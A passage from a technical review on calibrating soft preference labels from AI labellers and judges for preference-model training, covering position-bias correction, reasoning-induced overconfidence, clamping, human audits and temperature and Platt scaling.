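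We can't tell which description is correct from the two answers about a single pair. The choice between averages matters little in this example, but the two averages differ more when a probability is near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80 average to 0.895, while averaging their log-odds gives a probability of 0.952. As targets for the preference model, these correspond to score gaps of 2.1 and 3.0.

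Counting reversals also underestimates how many labels a constant bias affects. With b = 0.693, swapping the order reverses the choice only if the unbiased probability is between 0.33 and 0.67. A response with an unbiased probability of 0.90 is preferred in both orders, but its label is 0.95 in one and 0.82 in the other.

Asking about every pair in both orders doubles the number of queries. Zheng and colleagues propose PriDe, a method that needs fewer. It asks about a small sample of questions, such as 5%, in several orders to estimate the model's average preference for each letter. It then divides this preference out of the probabilities for the remaining questions, each of which needs only one query. For the 182,831 comparisons in Constitutional AI, this would take about 9,000 extra queries instead of 183,000. The estimates also worked reasonably well on other subjects, but accuracy could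 fall slightly when the subjects were very different, so they recommend estimating the preference again for new kinds of question. If the bias varies from pair to pair, PriDe corrects only its average, whereas asking in both orders can remove it from each label.

### Averaging over principles and wordings

Constitutional AI also averages over principles in effect by drawing them at random, although each label uses only one. With the usual logarithmic loss, the preference model's best prediction for a group of comparisons it cannot tell apart is the mean of their labels. Bai and colleagues report a resulting gain in robustness as a qualitative observation, without measuring it.

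A developer could instead query the labeller about the same pair under several principles and average the answers. This takes more compute, but the label no longer depends on a random draw of one principle. The developer can also look at the individual answers before averaging them. A mean of 0.50 can come from ten principles that each give 0.50, or from five that give 0.95 and five that give 0.05. In the second case the principles conflict, and a person may need to decide which should prevail.

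Averaging over several wordings of one principle is instead meant to remove the effect of phrasing. Cox and colleagues argue that an answer should depend on what a question means, so a model's uncertainty about the question is its average over all the ways of asking it. Their argument assumes that all wordings are equally likely and deserve equal weight. It also treats variation between wordings as pure error, which is reasonable for paraphrases but not for principles that set different standards.

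Averaging the probabilities from different wordings of a question can make labels underconfident, even if every individual answer is calibrated. Suppose the labeller favours the better response 80% of the time under each of two wordings, always gives the response it favours a probability of 0.80, and makes independent errors under the two wordings. When both answers favour the same response, the average is still 0.80, even though the second answer is further evidence for that response. Both answers are right with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so the response they agree on is better in 0.64/0.68, or 94%, of such cases.

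Averaging the log-odds also gives 0.80 here, so it does not fix the underconfidence. But 0.80 would be correct if the two wordings always led to the same mistakes. A model probably makes most of the same errors across paraphrases of a question, which limits the underconfidence.

Averaging probabilities also has its own flattening effect. For any two answers, the mean probability is at least as close to 50% as the probability that corresponds to the mean log-odds. Zheng and colleagues observed that averaging over orders made their models' probabilities markedly flatter, but they did not test whether this improved or worsened calibration. Flattening may improve calibration for a labeller that starts out overconfident, as many post-trained models do.

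### Access to token probabilities

All of this requires the probabilities of particular tokens. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read them, but providers of commercial models decide whether to expose them. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues could obtain GPT-3's probabilities through OpenAI's interface. Two years later, Zheng and colleagues received only text from gpt-3.5-turbo. In October 2026, Villuri and colleagues wrote that they tested only open models because the interfaces to frontier models do not expose logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities.

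Some commercial models' interfaces have returned log-probabilities for the few most probable tokens, which is enough to compute a soft label if both answer letters are among them. Providers can change what they return, so a developer has to check the specific model before planning to use soft labels.

If a model's probabilities are unavailable, a labeller can estimate them by asking the same question many times. Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from gpt-3.5-turbo. With 100 answers, the estimate is typically off by four percentage points if the true probability is 0.80. It is less useful near 0 and 1. If the true probability is 0.99, all 100 answers will agree 37% of the time, which gives a label of 1 and infinite log-odds. Labelling the Constitutional AI comparisons this way, with each pair in both orders, would take more than 36 million answers.

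Another option is to have the model write a score for each response. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) had ChatGPT compare and score two responses in both orders, then ranked them by their average scores. The rankings agreed with human evaluators on 78% of pairs for open questions but on only 48% for multiple-choice problems, where ChatGPT often rewarded detail and style over correctness. Averaging over both orders can't correct an error that the model makes in each. The resulting labels also rank the responses without giving a probability.

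## Labels given after written reasoning

Bai and colleagues got their most accurate labels on the 438 test comparisons by having the labeller write out its reasoning before choosing. But the labeller usually states its choice in that reasoning, so the probability it then assigns is close to 0 or 1, even when it could easily have argued for the other response. A developer who wants both this accuracy and trustworthy soft labels has to estimate the labeller's uncertainty in some other way.

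### How reasoning removes the doubt

When the labeller writes out its reasoning first, the text before its answer also includes its own argument. If the argument ends with "so response A is less harmful", the labeller will give A a probability of perhaps 0.98. This is a sensible prediction of the next token, but it no longer estimates how likely A is to be better.

The doubt now lies in which argument the model happens to write. In the wifi example, suppose that 70% of the chains of thought the labeller might write favour A, that 30% favour B, and that the labeller then gives the option it has named a probability of 0.98. Over all possible chains, the probability of A is

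p(A) = 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.69

A single chain of reasoning gives either 0.98 or 0.02. The 0.69 happens to equal the label given without reasoning, but the two can differ because reasoning can change which response a model rates higher.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports this collapse in language models used as judges. The paper also reports that a judge's average rating, weighted by the probability of each possible rating, was consistently a better guide than its most probable rating. Suppose a judge gives response A a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and response B a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The most probable rating is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. If the judge first writes that each response deserves a 4, both averages move to about 4 and the difference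 disappears. The collapse can therefore reduce accuracy as well as calibration.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning worsened the calibration of the answer's probability in most combinations of model and dataset. In one of the sharpest cases, InternVL3-9B's ECE on visual mathematics problems rose from 0.047 to 0.200.

### How much accuracy reasoning adds

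To get labels with reasoning, Lee and colleagues first asked PaLM 2 to explain which response was better. They then added the explanation to the original prompt and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2". The table shows how often the labels matched people's choices, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction, no examples | 76.1% → 77.5% | 67.8% → 69.1% | 69.4% → 70.6% |
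| Long instruction, no examples | 77.4% → 78.0% | 67.6% → 67.8% | 70.1% → 70.1% |
| Long instruction, one example | 76.2% → 77.4% | 67.6% → 67.4% | 71.5% → 69.9% |
| Long instruction, two examples | 76.3% → 76.8% | 67.3% → 67.4% | 71.6% → 69.2% |

Reasoning raised agreement on summaries under every prompt, by at most 1.4 points. On harmlessness, it lowered agreement by 1.6 and 2.4 points when the prompt included solved examples, and the best prompt, at 72.1%, used no reasoning.

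The explanations could also be wrong. In one case, PaLM 2 rejected a summary after misreading it as saying that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college. A misreading like this can make a labeller very confident.

PaLM 2's explanations of summaries averaged only 61 tokens, but newer models often write much longer reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) tests Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three collections of judging tasks, with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the models significantly more accurate, especially in domains that require a lot of it. The gain may be smaller for harmlessness labels, because a labeller can check a proof or a calculation step by step but has much less to check when comparing two polite refusals that differ in tone.

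Lee and colleagues also trained two assistants to write summaries, one on labels from the short instruction without reasoning and one on labels from the long instruction with reasoning. People preferred the second assistant's summaries 59% of the time, but the preference model used to train it agreed with people on fewer unseen pairs than the first assistant's did (74.2% against 77.9%). The labels differed in both instruction and reasoning, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two improved the assistant.

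### Clamping

Bai and colleagues forced the extreme probabilities into a fixed range. They report that a range of 20 to 80 percent slightly improved results and that 40 to 60 percent improved them further. Without this limit, the trained assistants learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues describe these as qualitative impressions and give no scores for the different ranges.

When the finished assistants were measured, the one trained on clamped labels with reasoning seemed slightly less helpful and slightly more harmless than the one trained on labels without reasoning. But the clamped labels also came from a post-trained model instead of a pretrained one, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clamping either.

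The table shows what clamping does to individual labels.

| Probability of A after reasoning | Log-odds | Clamped to 20–80% | Clamped to 40–60% | Log-odds at 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | −3.89 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.41 |

Clamping the probabilities to 40–60% leaves every label favouring the same response but removes all differences in confidence above 60%. A temperature of 9.6 would also turn 0.98 into 0.60, but it would turn 0.999 into 0.67 and 0.70 into 0.52. If nearly all the probabilities start out close to 0 or 1, clamping amounts to replacing hard labels of 1 and 0 with 0.6 and 0.4, so the developer has chosen one level of confidence for all pairs, easy or difficult.

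The right level of confidence depends on how often the labeller is correct. A labeller that picks the better response 80% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.98 is overconfident.

| Treatment | Label for the chosen response | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.192 | 0.80 |
| Clamped to 20–80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Clamped to 40–60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.59 |

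Clamping to 40–60% replaces overconfidence with underconfidence of about the same size, so the labels remain miscalibrated and the Brier score gets slightly worse. The logarithmic loss improves because clamping reduces the loss on a confident mistake from 3.91 to 0.92.

In this example the wider range is better on all three measures, but Bai and colleagues preferred the narrower one. Their labeller may have been right less often on the training pairs than on the test comparisons, which were probably easier. Or weaker labels may have suited the later training for reasons unrelated to calibration.

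### Averaging over several chains

Bai and colleagues mention another way to get a soft label after reasoning, which is to sample several chains for the same pair and average the resulting probabilities. This estimates the sum over possible chains that gave 0.69 above. If each chain ends in a probability of practically 0 or 1 and a share p of all chains favours A, the average over n chains has a standard error of

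√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.7 and five chains, the standard error is √(0.21/5), or about 0.20. Ten chains reduce it to 0.14, and 84 chains reduce it to 0.05.

Five chains are enough to distinguish a near-certain verdict from an even split, but not 0.6 from 0.8. In the example, all five chains favour A 17% of the time, giving a label of 1, and a majority favours B 16% of the time. Adding one imaginary vote for each response before dividing avoids labels of exactly 0 or 1. Five votes out of five then give 6/7, or 0.86.

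Averaging over more chains reduces only this sampling noise. If the labeller misreads a response the same way in every chain, the average probability will strongly favour the wrong answer.

Two groups tried averaging. Bai and colleagues averaged five chains of reasoning, which slightly improved accuracy. Lee and colleagues averaged 16 chains for each pair of summaries, sampled at several temperatures, and accuracy fell. In their experiment, the temperature applied to every word of the reasoning, so higher values made the explanations more varied.

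| Chains | Sampling temperature | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling produced worse explanations than always taking the most probable word. Four chains gave almost the same results as 16, which fits this suggestion. Lee and colleagues did not compare these results with a single chain sampled at a higher temperature, so averaging may still have improved on one sampled chain.

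Agreement between chains can also be a better measure of confidence than the probability after a single chain. *The Cost of Reasoning* found that reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between sampled answers in all 16 combinations of model and dataset it compared. Agreement was the best-calibrated of three measures in 13 of the 16 with reasoning, while the answer's probability was the best in 13 without it.

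The results are less consistent for judges. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, had several post-trained models reason about pairs of responses and sampled ten verdicts for each pair. They used the share of verdicts that agreed with the majority as the confidence. The table shows the ECE of this method and two others on comparisons labelled by people.

| Judge | Agreement among ten verdicts | Confidence stated by the judge | Probe |
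|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.093 |
| Llama 70B | 0.223 | 0.121 | 0.047 |
| Llama Scout, 109B | 0.325 | 0.089 | 0.058 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.065 | 0.194 | 0.077 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.193 | 0.223 | 0.171 |

Agreement tended to make the Llama models overconfident and Qwen and GPT-OSS underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues saw similar underconfidence when they counted pretrained models' answers to mathematics questions. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the difference between the judges to model family, but the form of the verdict may explain part of it, because that also varied by family. The Llama judges named the better response, the Qwen judges scored both, and GPT-OSS chose from a five-point scale that included a tie.

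The label also depends on how ties are counted. If four of ten chains end in a verdict for A, one in a verdict for B and five in a tie, ignoring the ties gives a label of 0.80, while counting each tie as half a vote for A gives 0.65. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that common rules for combining verdicts are inconsistent when ties are allowed. They propose a calibrated model of all three outcomes instead.

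When people disagree about a pair, the share of chains that favour A need not match the share of people who do. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models capture such disagreement in 60 set-ups across three tasks (*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*). An ordinary chain of thought helped models trained on human feedback, but the style of reasoning that models learn from rewards for checkably correct answers made performance worse. Such training favours reasoning that reaches one correct answer, which may not suit comparisons that have none. A developer who chooses a strong reasoning model for its accuracy may therefore get worse soft labels on contested pairs.

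### The cost of more chains

A single short explanation adds little to the cost of a label. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, comparing two summaries in both orders with reasoning would cost about 6 cents, against 67 cents for a person. The explanations made up less than one cent of the 6. Ten explanations for each order would raise the total to about 12 cents if the provider charged for reading the prompt only once per order. If each explanation ran to 1,000 tokens instead of 61, the total would be about $1.25, nearly twice the cost of using a person.

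Sampling five chains in each order for the 182,831 comparisons in Constitutional AI would require about 1.8 million chains, and each label would still have a sampling error of up to 0.16. A developer can use fewer chains by first asking for a label without reasoning, then sampling chains only for pairs with a probability near 50%. This reduces the number of chains most when many pairs are obvious, but it skips pairs where the labeller's first answer is confident and wrong.

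### Asking for a probability and reading internal activity

A labeller can also state its confidence as a number after reasoning. This requires only one chain of reasoning and no access to token probabilities. In tests by Radharapu and colleagues, stated confidence was usually too high, but it was often second only to their own method. Prompting the judges to reason about their uncertainty, using phrases that express doubt, made their stated confidence better calibrated.

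*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs. Where the token probability of A was between 0.8 and 1, it averaged 0.98, but A was better only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities in the same range averaged 0.88, and A was better 76% of the time. The average error over five bins, weighted equally however few pairs they contained, was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Stated probabilities were still too high in the bin where they averaged 0.69, as A was better only 46% of the time.

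Radharapu and colleagues propose a probe, a small linear model that predicts from a judge's internal activity whether its verdict is correct. It takes about a tenth of the computation of sampling ten verdicts, but it requires access to the judge's internals and thousands of training comparisons with known answers. In the table above, it had the lowest error for every judge except Qwen 32B. On RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, it often underestimated the chance that a verdict was correct and did worse than stated confidence.

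A probe with low calibration error could still fail to distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones. On the difficult comparisons in JudgeBench, the probe gave a randomly drawn correct verdict from Llama 8B higher confidence than a wrong one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. For Qwen 32B the figure was 71%. Labels from the Llama probe would have been reasonably calibrated on those pairs, with an ECE of 0.119, but would have given the preference model almost no information about which verdicts were correct.

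## Checking the probabilities against human judgements and correcting them

After choosing a labeller and a prompt, a developer still doesn't know whether the labels are calibrated on the pairs that need labelling. The model's documentation is unlikely to help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through the public reports on nine recent models, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, and found that none gave calibration figures. They add that research with language-model judges tends to assume the judges' confidence is calibrated without testing it. The developer therefore has to decide what the labels should match, then compare them with human judgements.

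### What a label of 0.6 should mean

A label of 0.6 for response A may mean that 60% of people would prefer A, or that the labeller is 60% sure A is better by the principle. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a small child. Response A gives the right dose in a curt tone, and response B warmly recommends too much. If the principle is to choose the less harmful response, a pharmacist will choose A without hesitation, so the probability that A is better should be close to 1. Ordinary raters who don't check the dose might choose A only 40% of the time, so a label that predicts their choices should be 0.4.

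Readers comparing two polite refusals may split 60 to 40 even though the principle favours neither. The model can then predict what share of readers will prefer each refusal, but there is no correct answer to predict.

The reference data a developer needs depends on what the probability means. If it predicts the share of people who prefer a response, the developer needs independent judgements from the population whose preferences matter. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this target as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer a given response. If it expresses confidence in a verdict about which response better follows a principle, the developer needs reviewers who understand the principle and have time to look up facts. When these reviewers disagree, they should discuss the pair of responses until they find the mistake or conclude that the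 principle doesn't settle it.

This choice is hard to notice with quiz questions, because informed people agree on the answers. Kadavath and colleagues describe correctness as accepted truth "in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)", which covers both targets. Constitutional AI trained one preference model on both kinds of label. Its harmlessness labels were estimates of a verdict under a principle, while its helpfulness labels were individual crowdworkers' preferences.

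### Disagreement and ignorance

Even if the target is the share of people who prefer an option, a label of 0.6 can be right for two reasons. The input may be ambiguous, which more knowledge can't change, or the model may lack knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish these two sources of uncertainty, but standard calibration measures don't separate them.

If 100 pairs all have the label 0.6, people might split 60 to 40 on every pair, or they might unanimously prefer A in 60 pairs and B in the other 40. With one rater per pair, A wins about 60 times in both cases and the labels look calibrated. Adding a second rater distinguishes the cases, because two raters will agree on about 52% of the pairs in the first (0.6² + 0.4²) and on all of them in the second. In the second case, a better labeller could have given labels of 1 and 0.

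Disagreement between raters also limits how well any labeller can score. In Anthropic's earlier work, researchers agreed with crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons. If both groups were random draws from one population of raters, the average of q(1 − q), where q is the share of people who prefer A, was (1 − 0.63)/2, or 0.185. This is the lowest Brier score any labels could have had against individual choices, and no labeller could have matched those choices more than about 75% of the time. A Brier score of 0.20 would therefore be close to the best possible on such data, though it would be poor on exam questions.

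Disagreement among people is another reason to use soft labels. If 70% of people prefer A, a label of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 against a randomly chosen rater, while a label of 1 has 0.30. Li and colleagues point out that a single human annotator who can only answer A or B also predicts other people's answers less well than a person or model that reports the true share.

### The audit

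A check of the labels against human judgements has seven steps.

1. *Draw pairs at random from the data to be labelled.* A benchmark usually contains clearer differences than two responses from the same assistant. The developer can draw extra pairs from ranges of probability that are rare, but then has to weight any overall figure accordingly.
2. *Produce the labels exactly as for training.* The prompt, the solved examples and any averaging over orders should be the same.
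3. *Collect human judgements without showing the labels.* Each rater should see the responses in a random order, since people may also favour one position. If the labeller used a randomly drawn principle, reviewers who give verdicts need the same one.
4. *Ask a second person about part of the sample.* This measures disagreement.
5. *Set half of the pairs aside.* The developer fits any correction to one half and tests it on the other.
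6. *Plot a reliability diagram* of the stated probability of A against the share of judgements for A, with the sampling error of each point.
7. *Repeat the comparison for subgroups*, at least by topic, by difference in length and by the order in which the labeller saw the responses.

The sampling error determines how many pairs the audit needs. If people choose A in 70% of the pairs in a bin, the observed share from 50 pairs has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or 6.5 percentage points. The table shows how the standard error shrinks as bins contain more pairs.

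| Pairs in the bin | Standard error at 70% | Range that contains 95% of observed shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 57% to 83% |
| 140 | 3.9 points | 62% to 78% |
| 530 | 2.0 points | 66% to 74% |

Suppose the labeller states 80% but is right only 70% of the time. A bin of about 140 pairs gives an 80% chance of detecting the error at the 5% significance level. If the labeller is right 75% of the time, the same chance of detection requires about 530 pairs. An audit with five bins therefore requires about 700 pairs to detect errors of ten percentage points, or 2,800 to detect them separately in each of four topics.

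Subgroups are easier to check with one average than with a full diagram. For length, the developer can average the probability that the labeller gives to the longer response in each pair. If the average is 0.62 and people choose the longer response 54% of the time, the labels overstate people's preference for longer responses by eight points. With 400 pairs, the standard error of that gap is at most 2.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The same comparison works for the response that the labeller saw first. For each topic, the developer can compare the average probability of the labeller's favoured response with the share of human judgements that chose that response.

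For a fixed number of judgements, collecting one on each of many pairs estimates a bin's average more precisely than collecting many on a few pairs. Suppose the true shares in a bin average 70% and vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the bin's average is 2.0 points with one judgement on each of 500 pairs, and 3.4 points with ten judgements on each of 50 pairs. Repeated judgements are useful for estimating the share on an individual pair, but even with ten raters, the standard error is 14 points when the true share is 70%.

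Random selection also allows the developer to correct averages over the whole dataset. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse a method called prediction-powered inference, which subtracts a judge's average error on a small human-labelled sample from its average on all the data:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all pairs − (judge's rate − people's rate on the audited pairs)

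If a labeller prefers the longer response in 62% of 100,000 pairs, but in the audited pairs it does so 63% of the time and people do so 55% of the time, subtracting the 8-point difference gives a corrected rate of 54%. This estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the labeller is, as long as the audited pairs are chosen at random. However, it doesn't show which of the 100,000 labels are wrong, so the preference model would still learn from the original labels.

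### Fitting a correction

If the audit finds that the labels are miscalibrated, the developer can rescale the log-odds of A, written L. Temperature scaling divides them by one fitted number, T. Platt scaling, which Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, fits two numbers, a and b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(aL + b))

Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. With either method, the developer chooses the parameter values that minimize average logarithmic loss on the first half of the audited pairs.

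This worked example fits 400 invented pairs. The labeller received each pair in only one order, and its log-odds took four values, with 100 pairs at each value.

| Log-odds of A | Stated probability of A | People chose A | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 77% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 55% | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 31% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 14% | 0.19 | 0.14 |

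The best temperature is 2.03, and the best Platt values are a = 0.50 and b = −0.30. At the best Platt fit, the corrected probabilities add up to 177, the number of pairs in which people chose A. The two totals also match when we weight each pair by its log-odds. These two conditions determine a and b, and standard software solves for them quickly.

The temperature corrects the overconfidence but leaves the probability of A too high in every row, because the labeller favours the first response and a temperature can't remove that bias. In this example, people are evenly split when the labeller gives A a probability of 0.65 (log-odds of 0.6).

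The developer applies both corrections to the other 400 pairs. Suppose people chose A in 75, 58, 28 and 15 pairs in the four groups of 100. The average logarithmic loss is 0.656 for the original labels, 0.575 after temperature scaling and 0.566 after Platt scaling, so temperature scaling alone gives most of the improvement.

A fit uses all the pairs at once, so it needs fewer pairs than a reliability diagram with many bins. With 400 pairs, the standard error of a is about 0.06, which gives a 95% range of about 1.6 to 2.6 for the temperature. With 100 pairs, the range would be about 1.4 to 3.6. Fitting a new temperature is safer than borrowing one from another model, such as the 2.5 that worked for Anthropic's assistant.

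If the labeller sees every pair in both orders and the developer averages the log-odds, it is arbitrary which response is called A, so swapping the two must turn p into 1 − p. Platt scaling satisfies this only if its intercept b is zero, which makes it temperature scaling.

An additional term can correct a bias unrelated to order. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) describes a form of Platt scaling that includes features of the comparison, such as its topic. To correct for length, the developer could add c to the log-odds if A is the longer response and subtract c if B is. With a = 0.5, b = 0 and c = −0.33, a label of 0.73 becomes 0.54 if A is longer and 0.70 if B is.

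### A comparison of correction methods

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* also compares several corrections on four benchmarks with known answers. Li first combined the verdicts of between 38 and 174 judges into one probability for each comparison, then rescaled it with a correction fitted to half of the data. The best results came from beta calibration, which gives the logarithms of p and 1 − p separate weights:

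corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a ln p + b ln(1 − p) + c))

On RewardBench, the average logarithmic loss fell from 0.411 to 0.229 with temperature scaling, to 0.022 with Platt scaling and to 0.006 with beta calibration. A loss of 0.006 would mean that the corrected probabilities almost always give the correct label with near certainty.

The ranking is probably an artefact. On RewardBench 2, a harder collection, the combined judges were right in 84.2% of comparisons. Temperature scaling left this accuracy unchanged, but Platt scaling raised it to 98.8% and beta calibration to 100%. A correction that uses only the combined probability has no new information about which response is better, so it should not be able to fix nearly all the mistakes. The better response was probably labelled "1" in every comparison. Platt scaling and beta calibration can then learn to output "1" every time, while temperature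 scaling can't, because it never moves a probability across 50%. The results for Platt scaling also conflict, with a loss on JudgeBench of 0.012 in one comparison and 1.230 in another.

Developers can make the same mistake in their own audits if they list the preferred response first in every pair. They should randomly choose which response is A, and treat a large rise in accuracy after rescaling as a sign of an error in the data.

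In the same paper, Li tested whether weighting comparisons by signs of their reliability, such as the rater's proficiency in English, the number of reviews or signs of fatigue, improves predictions. The paper reports null results on six datasets of subjective preferences, including PRISM and two collections of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. On four datasets, even the best sign changed the logarithmic loss by at most 0.0002, and on the other two, weighting made the predictions worse. The tests did not involve recalibrating probabilities, so they are not evidence against temperature or Platt scaling. They do suggest that readily available facts about the raters can't replace second judgements.

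### What rescaling cannot mend

Temperature scaling never changes which response the labeller chooses, so it can't correct a preference for a warm response that gives the wrong dose. Platt scaling can reverse choices whose probability is near 50%, but it adjusts all pairs with the same log-odds in the same way, so it can't single out those with wrong doses.

A fit can repair one kind of wrong ranking, where the labeller is wrong more often than right. A labeller that is right 30% of the time on a certain type of pair is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its choices. The fitted value of a would then be negative. Li makes this point about panels of judges and gives each judge's verdict a weight of ln(r/(1 − r)), where r is the judge's accuracy. The weight is 0.85 at 70% accuracy and −0.85 at 30%. One possible case is the pretrained model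 that chose the better response in only 23% of RewardBench's pairs with offensive requests. Rewriting the prompt is still the better remedy, because the reversal may not hold for other types of pair.

Otherwise, correcting wrong choices requires new information, such as a second labeller. Suppose one labeller is right 80% of the time, another is right 70% of the time, and they make independent mistakes. Each labeller's weight is the log-odds of being right, which is 1.39 for the first and 0.85 for the second. If both choose A, the weights add up to 2.23 and A gets a label of 0.90. If they disagree, the difference of 0.54 gives the first labeller's choice a label of 0.63. Models with similar training often make the same mistakes, so the developer should fit the two weights to the audit data instead of assuming independence.

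A single correction also fails when errors differ by topic. Suppose a labeller always gives its choice a probability of 80%, but is right 65% of the time on medical questions and 95% of the time on privacy questions. If the topics are equally common, it is right 80% of the time overall. The best single temperature for the pooled data is then 1, which leaves every probability off by 15 points. Separate temperatures of 2.24 for medicine and 0.47 for privacy would correct the probabilities on both topics.

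Fitting a separate temperature for each topic requires enough data in each one. With 100 medical pairs, the observed accuracy could easily be from 55% to 75%, and the fitted temperature would range from about 7 down to 1.3. With so little data, it may be better to keep the common temperature or move only part of the way towards the topic's own value.

### Training a judge to match the spread of votes

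Fine-tuning changes the judge itself, so it can improve rankings as well as confidence estimates. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two post-trained models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write down the share of annotators who would prefer response B to response A. The response pairs came from JudgeLM, a collection of instructions with answers from 11 open models.

They compared two kinds of training that used the same number of judgements. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each and had to write the observed share. In reinforcement learning, it saw 50,000 comparisons with one vote each. If the vote was y (1 for B and 0 for A) and the model wrote the probability p, the reward was

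1 − (p − y)²

If a share q of annotators prefers B, the average reward is 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(q − p), so the reward is highest when p equals q. For q = 0.7, the average reward is 0.79 if the model writes 0.7 and only 0.70 if it writes 1. The reward therefore encourages the model to report the true share, even though it is trained only on single votes. A reward for picking the right option would instead favour complete certainty.

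The table compares these methods with the unmodified models' token probabilities, before and after correction. "Error" is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the share of votes on 1,000 test comparisons with ten votes each. "Agreement" is how often a judge picked the majority's choice.

| Method | Gemma: error | Gemma: agreement | Gemma: ECE | Qwen: error | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: ECE |
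|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 81% | 0.129 | 0.178 | 74% | 0.210 |
| With the "N/A" correction | 0.138 | 78% | 0.160 | 0.155 | 76% | 0.189 |
| With a fitted temperature | 0.084 | 81% | 0.083 | 0.117 | 74% | 0.153 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 83% | 0.097 | 0.114 | 83% | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 87% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 86% | 0.102 |

A fitted temperature gave Gemma a lower ECE than either kind of fine-tuning and came close to reinforcement learning on error, although Li and colleagues write that their methods did better on all measures. Training mainly improved Gemma's choices, raising agreement by six points. For Qwen, reinforcement learning was clearly better on every measure. The "N/A" correction, which subtracts the preference a model shows for empty input, made Gemma's labels worse but improved Qwen's.

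Reinforcement learning also reduced position bias, partly because the training data included every comparison in both orders. Qwen's token probabilities favoured the same response in both orders for 65% of comparisons before training and 90% after. Scaling the probabilities with a temperature instead left the figure at 65%.

Even the best judge had a mean squared error of 0.076, which corresponds to a typical difference of 28 percentage points. Some of this error is noise in the reference, but with ten votes, that noise can account for at most 0.025 of the 0.076.

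Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning fits the earlier calculation that many pairs with one judgement each are more useful than a few pairs with ten. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the training methods also differed.

The greater problem is that all the votes, for both training and the table, came from Gemini-2.5-Flash rather than people. Each prompt included a randomly chosen persona to vary Gemini's answers. The judges therefore learned to predict how its answers vary between personas, which may differ from how people disagree. The only test against people used PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three people. After reinforcement learning, Gemma agreed with the human majority on 73% of them, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This is evidence of better choices, but the majority vote of three people is of little use for checking whether a judge's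 0.6 matches a split of 60 to 40.

### Fitting probabilities to human votes

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, fitted their correction to real human votes. Their aim was to rank 55 models as visitors to Chatbot Arena would. Eight open models acted as judges, and each compared about 25,000 pairs of responses. A judge graded both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, in both orders. The average difference between the grades, s, became a soft label:

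p = 1 / (1 + e^−βs)

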